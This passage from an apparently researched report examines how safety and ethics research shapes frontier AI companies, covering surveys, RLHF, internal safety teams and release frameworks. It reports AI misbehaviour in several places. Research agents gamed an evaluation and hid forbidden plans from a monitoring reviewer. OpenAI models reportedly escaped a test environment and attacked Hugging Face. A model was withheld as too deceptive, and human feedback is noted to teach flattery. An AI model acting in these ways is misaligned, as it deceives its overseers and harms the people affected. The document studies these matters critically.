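| Audited a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The machine learning and language conferences published 97.5% of all papers in the sample, so safety papers were about as likely to appear there as any other AI paper. Safety papers also mostly evaluated models with automatic scores, as capability papers do. This suggests that safety has become an ordinary technical specialty, whereas a third of ethics papers appeared at three small conferences of their own.

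Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned it, and none named Black communities, which they attribute to a conception of humanity that excludes Black people. They deliberately used frontier developers' narrow definition of safety, which classes most work on social bias as ethics, and this partly explains the low figure for harm to social groups. The definition does not explain why so few safety papers study people, because research that fits it can also do so, for example by testing whether a chatbot manipulates its users or whether engineers notice when an AI agent deceives them.

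A likely explanation is that safety research entered the field by adopting its standards. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how some researchers turned the fear of human extinction into the problem of matching a machine's objective to what people want, while others turned the fear of unequal treatment into the problem of satisfying a mathematical definition of fairness. Both groups gained authority by presenting a social problem as one that engineers could solve. An important step for safety was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, then at Google, wrote with five colleagues in 2016. It replaced speculation about superintelligence with five research problems, very close to what Kuhn called puzzles, that a graduate student could start working on with existing tools. One was how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in its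 reward.

Adopting the field's standards also affected which dangers safety researchers studied. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72% of the conference safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered scheming by models, control of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, although such dangers are the main reason frontier safety frameworks exist. Companies and government institutes publish some of this work in their own reports, so the conference count understates the total.

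For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than others did, and to collaborate less across disciplines. Limited money, time and access to participants also held people back, so the preference for automatic scores is only part of the explanation. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference for bringing safety and ethics together, so technical researchers who would never attend it may be even less interested in such studies.

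### What AI researchers believe

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about risk since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

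The median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Support for more safety research rose to 72%, from 49% in 2016, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. But respondents disagreed on what pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

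Nine in ten people did not reply, so the results could easily be off in either direction. Katja Grace defends the AI Impacts surveys' methods as better than usual for this subject in her *FAQ*, which gives a response rate of only 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' larger survey. In that survey, just 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two results are compatible, because a person can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something likelier. Similarly, many more AI Impacts respondents were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals (46%).

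Polls from autumn 2026 are newer but provide weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers Cybernews questioned in October wanted the most advanced development to slow down. Even a random sample of that size could be off by nine percentage points. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping such development.

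Widespread concern does not show that moral and safety considerations influence decisions. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents staff at frontier developers, who now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. Its respondents have more influence over academic research than almost anyone else, since they write the papers, review them and train the students. Yet 72% of them wanted a different balance from the one they had jointly produced. A reviewer who fears that AI could cause human extinction is still asked to judge papers on novelty and accuracy, and a doctoral student who shares the fear still needs publications. Each can reasonably think that acting alone would affect their own career but change nothing else.

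People who believe AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do, as the even split on pace shows. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases may accept a 10% risk that a colleague finds intolerable. They could argue about this for years without changing the company's plans, because neither of them decides those plans.

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. In posts quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, capability research at OpenAI is closer to being insulated from safety deliberation, whereas at Anthropic the deliberation happens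 but competition overrides it. Coxon left in protest, so he is not a neutral witness, but he worked on capability research at both companies.

### Training on human judgements

The best-known technique to come out of safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It addresses the difficulty that people often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and a system that learns from a bad formula may satisfy it in ways its designers never wanted. The technique replaces the formula with human choices:

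1. The system makes two attempts at a task, and a person picks the better one.
2. Engineers use many such choices to train a second system, called a reward model, which gives every attempt a score *r*. It estimates the probability that a person would prefer attempt A to attempt B as 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A)), where *e* is about 2.718. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%.
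3. The original system practises, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. People judge some of the new attempts, because the system may have found behaviour that scores well but that a person would dislike.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, as part of their work on safety. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices, which took a person less than an hour. The team included Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later helped found Anthropic. Amodei and Brown also worked on GPT-3, so at least some of the team did both safety and capability research.

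In 2022 OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3. The original model had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. People then preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion, so human feedback had improved usefulness more than an over hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November, and competitors soon rushed to produce their own chatbots.

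Safety improved too, but less. The trained models made up fewer facts and, when asked to be respectful, produced less abuse, but they were no less biased on the company's tests. People also tend to reward answers that flatter or agree with them, so training on their choices can teach a model to do both. Bo and colleagues observe that the technique treats the human "as a training signal instead of the subject of research". The contractors' rankings showed which answers they liked, which is a poor guide to whether a model harms its users.

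This history shows that safety research is relevant to capability research, because safety researchers developed human feedback, a method that made frontier models useful enough to sell. But a company can adopt a method without sharing the concern that produced it. An executive who had never thought about loss of control would still have wanted human feedback for ChatGPT, because customers preferred the results. The third question asked of any decision is whether it differed from what commercial criteria alone would have produced. Once the method existed, the decision to use it did not. The safety concern made a difference earlier, when researchers chose to work on the method.

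Some safety researchers regret the result because ChatGPT intensified the competition that discourages precautions. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that others would soon have found such a simple technique and that solving the easy part of the problem freed people to work on harder parts. Both arguments are plausible, but no one can observe how fast the industry would have moved without his paper. In September 2026, he still saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

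### Founders who feared AI

The founders of three leading developers discussed the dangers of AI before their companies had much to sell. Shane Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that December he, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to safety. In 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts.

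On safety, these companies are strong evidence against insulation. Their founders had technical knowledge, money and a great deal of influence over what the companies did, although Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI's board was able to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The founders' fears affected the release of finished products, and also helped determine who would build frontier models and in what kind of organisation. Their public warnings were probably not just advertising, even though calling a product dangerous can make it seem powerful. Altman's essay came ten months before he had an AI company to advertise, and Legg's interview attracted little attention outside a small community.

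A counterargument is that safety concerns became a reason to build AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic made the related argument that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a company that wants to study those dangers needs such models.

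This kind of reasoning can justify building AI no matter how dangerous it is. If AI looks safe, there is no reason to hold back, and if it looks dangerous, it becomes more important for careful people to build it first. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely is an exception, but he would have to decide whether that was the case while running a company whose survival depended on the answer.

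Whether another careful company makes the world safer also depends on how careful it remains. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that competition could make it less careful. In the earlier example of two teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and take every precaution, adding a third identical team reduces the safety level each team chooses to two-thirds and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%. The founders would object that their companies are not identical to the others. A cautious company with a lead can use some of that lead to take precautions, and rivals may copy its methods. This is a fair objection to the model, but it applies only if a company founded for safety behaves differently from its competitors, and its founders' motives are not proof that it does.

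By its own account, Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. This put Anthropic at a disadvantage when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and captured most of the public's attention. Claude became publicly available in March 2023, after the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. Safety concerns held back the release, but only after Anthropic had built the model, which fits the weaker form of the insulation claim better than the strong one.

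The founders' example is weaker evidence that research is connected to ethics. Their stated fears were mostly about loss of control and who would own a very powerful technology. None of them started a company out of comparable concern for the consent of people whose writing trains a model or the pay of workers who label its data.

### AI systems that do safety research

Safety research on human feedback improved capability, and a study from August 2026 shows that capability research can also influence safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could do safety research itself. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, social bias and privacy violations, five agents running on the model spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to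 reduce it.

An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a method. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

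Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by raising its scores on two benchmarks and neglecting a third. The program also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

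For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

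A further test more closely resembled how a frontier developer works. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though it provides little evidence about behaviour outside the ten categories.

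Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in eight it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. None of the methods reported in the study came from this cheating, but the monitors may have missed other cases.

A larger limitation is that the agents needed benchmarks. Social bias and privacy were on the list because researchers had already devised tests for them, but no test could determine whether Anthropic should train its next model. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. This would make each experiment slow, and they worry that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome,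 in which humans and AI agents overlook the same systematic errors in research that is hard to check. A developer could then become confident that a dangerous model was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

The study supports Anthropic's argument that safety research benefits from more capable models, and gives the company another reason to build them. The procedure would work just as well for capability research, because an engineer could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics and leave most of the rest unchanged. How much these agents do for safety will depend on how many a company assigns to safety research and how much computing power it gives them.

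## Safety teams, computing budgets and boards inside the companies

Even good safety researchers depend on their employer for chips, access to its models and a chance to be heard. Executives control all three and can withdraw them at short notice. How a company has treated its safety and ethics teams is therefore better evidence of their influence than their existence is.

### What gives a team influence

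The reporting line determines who hears a concern first. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, a warning about a training run goes first to the person whose results depend on that run. Federal Reserve rules address a similar problem with financial risk at large American banks by requiring the chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that no manager in between can withhold bad news.

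Safety research also needs computing power. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train models on the same chips that capability researchers want. With its own computing budget, a safety team can pursue an unpromising idea for months. Otherwise it has to request chips for each project, and will probably learn to propose whatever pleases the person allocating them.

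Early access matters because some dangers take a long time to find. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. One GPT-4 tester said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. Automation saves time only on dangers that someone already knows how to test for.

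Some teams can delay or refuse a launch, while others can only advise. Before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety team only had to persuade Amodei, and it succeeded. A right to refuse matters when the chief executive won't listen, but it does little by itself, because a team that first sees a model the night before launch has no findings on which to base a refusal.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

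In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, they asked whether language models had become too big. ZDNet's *Ethics of AI* describes the paper's two main concerns. One was electricity use, since training an earlier model had emitted an estimated 284 tons of carbon dioxide, 57 times what one person is responsible for in a year. The other was that the training text had grown too large for anyone to document or clean, so models would learn and repeat its prejudices. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

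Google at first approved the paper for submission to a conference. In November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

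Jeff Dean, then the head of AI at Google, told staff that the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. He said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Google declined the conditions Gebru set for staying, and she resigned. Gebru said that Dean had fired her over the email to colleagues. Her supporters said that internal reviewers normally checked papers for confidential information and did not assess how well they covered earlier research. According to ZDNet, 2,695 Google employees signed a petition in her support. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

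Dean's criticism about efficiency had some merit. In 2021 researchers at Google and Berkeley, including Dean, calculated that the published estimate behind the 284 tons was 88 times too high. But Gebru and her co-authors had taken the figure from earlier published research, and authors can usually correct such an error during revision. Their paper passed peer review and appeared in 2021. Reuters reported that in 2020 Google had introduced an extra review of papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases reviewers had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. This makes it harder to believe that Google objected only to the scholarship.

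The ethical concern reached senior managers through people Google had hired to raise such concerns. But neither side's account includes a discussion of whether Google should train smaller models. The managers treated the paper as a publication to approve or reject, so the argument was about what Google's employees could say in public. The team's work could embarrass the company, but it had no formal connection to decisions about model size.

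### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was chief scientist and a board member, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the four years.

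OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023, which could be much less than a fifth of what it would use over the next four years. The company's supply was growing fast at the time. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 25 in the first year, and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 25 + 75 + 225 + 675 = 1,000 units over the four years, and the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total. The announcement also gave no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have kept its word by delivering everything in the fourth year.

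The team seems not to have received even its share of the smaller amount. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Kahn also reported that the team never came close to getting 20%, and that its members did not know how the company would calculate the figure. Anonymous former colleagues may have had grievances, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

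Leike resigned from OpenAI within hours of Sutskever, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

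Few people in the industry had more technical authority than Sutskever and Leike, and they raised their concern years before the systems they feared could exist. They won a public promise of computing power but later lost the argument over chips. If Leike's account is accurate, OpenAI's leaders overrode the team, since they knew what it wanted and preferred other uses for the chips. When a safety budget has no schedule, the team has to argue for its share again whenever chips are short, in competition with products that bring in money.

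More safety staff left OpenAI over the following months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the company, that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) had left, leaving about 16. Kokotajlo had resigned that spring, so he knew about the later departures only second-hand.

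### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board formally had more power over research than any safety team. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

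More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many employees had a financial interest in stability because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to remove the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power.

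It is less clear whether the directors acted because of safety. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had misled the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions" and had not told it in advance about the 2022 launch of ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024). The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts can be true, since directors who cannot trust what they are told about safety have reason to distrust the chief executive, even if no particular product alarms them. In Altman's defence, OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview of technology that customers could already use, and hardly anyone there expected it to become so popular. Still, if the directors learned of the launch only afterwards, they had no chance to object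 before it was decided.

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of the board in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee that could delay releases. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the change on conditions that preserved several powers:

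- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

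The committee has a stronger right to refuse than any safety team in these cases. However, its explicit power to halt applies to releases, which fits the weaker form of the insulation claim. The Foundation's and the company's boards also began with nearly the same members, and Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 addressed their letter of protest partly to his committee. At least some staff therefore thought the committee was worth appealing to.

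### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

Early in the year, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its aim of benefiting all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam has since left.

In July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest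 Executive Departure* (2026) also covers Chen's memo, in which he argued for integrating safety and research because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary, objects that Glaese reports to Chen, who is responsible for that faster pace.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides accept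 that senior staff now handle the dangers subject by subject, so they disagree mainly about whether those people still form a team.

If a model used its hacking skills to steal a dangerous genetic sequence from a laboratory, the cybersecurity and biology leaders might each see a moderate result in their own field. Somebody would have to combine the two findings, and OpenAI's answer implies that this is now Jain's job. Spreading knowledge over several groups creates the conditions for what Vaughan called structural secrecy, but specialists who work beside the relevant researchers may also understand each danger better. The news looked worse because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

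Later events support both sides. Jain's job became permanent, and in September she publicly explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive to release, so safety findings were still reaching the people who decide on launches. But David Robinson resigned at about the time of the three dismissals. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) describes him as leader of the safety transparency team, which worked on system cards, though several headlines called him OpenAI's head of safety. He blamed the company's culture and its unsafe approach to developing AI, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, and wrote that developers need new science before they build much more capable systems.

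Ethics has fared worse than safety in these changes. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. The mission alignment team was already gone, so OpenAI had lost the person and the team whose titles gave them the most reason to ask who benefits from its models. Safety still had a vice-president, though she had to divide her attention.

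### Google moves its responsibility team

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. The move would place the team closer to the people who lobby governments. The team assesses the chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that some employees feared the team would lose independence and access, and therefore its ability to spot threats in new models.

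Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that Helen King, who leads the team, gave staff assurances about access to models, computing power and headcount. Those are the right things to promise. A team outside DeepMind might find it easier to criticise DeepMind's models, because its managers are no longer responsible for how fast the laboratory releases them. But global affairs also has an interest in favourable assessments, because its staff have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe.

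Google had itself argued for keeping such staff close to research. In April 2024 it moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Building for our AI future*. In 2022 it had put another ethics review team, known as RESIN, into the compliance unit of its global affairs division. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Google said this would make governance more centralised, but some members feared they would end up protecting the company more than its customers. Google later broke the team up. This precedent explains why King's colleagues wanted assurances, though one case doesn't show what will happen to her team.

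The move was part of a larger reorganisation. Demis Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that "we have to accelerate all this work". One of three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the loss of a separate chief executive a "small step" in a long trend away from independence. Earlier in that trend, Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014 but never named its members, and in 2021 it ended years of talks about giving the laboratory more legal autonomy.

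Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, still leads the technical teams that study the safety of artificial general intelligence, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates its research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, written before the move to global affairs, names King as one of the council's two chairs. If she keeps that post, someone from global affairs will help review research before it becomes a product, whereas most of the safety powers at OpenAI apply later.

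### Integration or loss of independence

OpenAI put safety under research and Google put responsibility under policy, yet critics of both companies feared a loss of independence. These criticisms can be consistent, because independence depends less on a team's department than on whether its new superiors suffer when it finds a problem. Glaese's superiors suffer if a finding delays a model, and King's suffer if a finding embarrasses Google in front of a regulator.

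The case for integration is still serious. Safety researchers who trained models themselves invented the method of training models with human feedback, and a separate department that only comments on finished models would probably not have done so. A safety researcher who attends planning meetings can suggest a different design while it is still easy to change. Staff outside the research group may keep their independence but hear about the design too late. Banks try to get both early involvement and independence by placing some risk staff alongside the traders and having the chief risk officer report separately to the board.

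Titles and memos cannot show which of these has happened. The following records could, if a company published them or let outsiders read them.

| Record | Suggests integration | Suggests loss of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Date on which safety staff first get a new model | Earlier than before the change | No earlier, or just before launch |
| Requests for computing power | Managers grant most of them, even near a launch | Managers refuse them when capability teams are short of chips |
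| Contact with the board | The head of safety meets directors without research or policy executives | Findings reach directors only through those executives |
| Training plans | Safety findings change runs before they start | Findings lead only to extra safeguards at release |
| Drafts of system cards | Unfavourable results survive into the published version | Executives shorten or remove them |

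The records on training plans would be the most useful, because a company could improve the other four just to look careful, without changing what it builds. A decline in published safety work would be weaker evidence than it seems, since staff who join research projects may have less time to write papers.

### What people in these jobs report

Interviews with ethics and responsible AI staff give a more ordinary picture than resignations do. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most described work that started in response to bad publicity, a customer's question or a possible regulation. People often did this work on top of their official duties, and employers rarely counted it in performance reviews.

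For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They found three main obstacles. Product teams cared most about launch dates, so they saw ethical questions as delays. Managers set numerical goals, and ethics staff struggled to quantify harms that had not happened. Companies also reorganised so often that ethics staff kept losing the colleagues who told them about new projects and trusted their judgement. Many could not require changes and had to rely on persuasion, at some risk to their careers, and the risk was greatest for those from marginalised groups. Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling, meaning that companies' ethics policies are disconnected from their practices and outcomes.

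The finding about reorganisation suggests a third reading of the changes at OpenAI and Google. Even a well-designed merger can weaken a team for months, because people without formal authority need to know whom to contact to have influence. OpenAI has repeatedly moved its safety staff within the company since 2024, so they may have been weakened in this way several times, regardless of which structure was best.

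Formal procedures can partly make up for missing contacts. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI. They found that much of the fairness work came from individuals acting on their own initiative. Participants thought a checklist could give these people a legitimate occasion to speak up, provided the company did not treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

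The people in these studies chose to take part, and they mostly worked on fairness in ordinary products, not on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A safety team that tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons has a clearer number to report than a fairness team does, and several companies have frameworks that attach some consequence to the result. That is a reason to expect safety staff to have more influence than the people Rakova and Ali interviewed. But the struggle over chips at OpenAI suggests that this advantage shrinks when the safety team's research doesn't immediately affect a launch.

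### Counting people and chips

Staff numbers are hard to use as a measure of companies' priorities because the available figures describe very different groups. Google's 90 people include staff who assess finished models, Kokotajlo's 16 were researchers concerned with one long-term danger, and OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven people who promoted the company's purpose. Expressing each figure as a share of the company's total staff would not make them comparable.

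The share of computing power spent on safety depends even more on what counts as safety. Suppose a developer with 1,000 chips uses 30 for research on controlling future models, 70 for testing current ones, and 150 for training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The safety share is 3% if only the first use counts, 10% if testing is included, and 25% if all three are. The third use is the most disputable because that training also makes the model easier to sell.

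Anthropic's September 2026 measurements include figures on how it divides its computing power. These are more useful than a pledge because the company can repeat the measurements and outsiders can follow the trend. To show whether a safety team has influence, such figures would need to separate research on future dangers from work that every product needs, and to include how much computing power the team requested and how much it received. It would have been much harder for OpenAI to miss its 20% pledge unnoticed if it had reported both amounts every quarter.

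## Company rules that can stop training or release

OpenAI's Superalignment team had to argue for chips again whenever chips ran short. Frontier safety frameworks could spare safety staff such arguments, because they specify in advance what a company will do if a model proves dangerous. METR proposed the idea in 2023 and a developer first tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work on their most capable models several times, and these cases can be used to check how much the rules influenced such decisions.

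### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow roughly the same procedure, though each company uses its own terms. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is a good example because the company published something about nearly every step.

1. **Threshold.** The company describes in advance an ability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High level, for abilities that make existing dangers worse, and a Critical level, for abilities that create new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.
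2. **Test.** Staff check whether the model has the ability. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. It might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and then had experts try the model on a real browser and operating system.
3. **Safeguards.** The company has to reduce the risk that the ability creates. For Astra, this meant guarding against criminals who might use the model and against the model acting without permission.
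4. **Sign-off.** An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them.
5. **Consequence.** The company releases the model, restricts it or holds it back. OpenAI decided to release Astra but to give only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

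OpenAI's framework sets a fairly specific threshold but no comparably specific standard for safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for "sufficiently". If an attacker tried ten disguises and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. OpenAI therefore adds other layers, such as software that watches for abuse. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal rate whether all the layers together are enough, and the leaders who judge this also want to sell the model.

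The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. They cover weapons, hacking and manipulation, as well as models that could greatly speed up AI research or resist human control. When a model reaches one, an internal body reviews the argument that the model is safe to launch. Anthropic's policy worked similarly, with stricter consequences, until the company rewrote it in February 2026.

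### What the frameworks leave out

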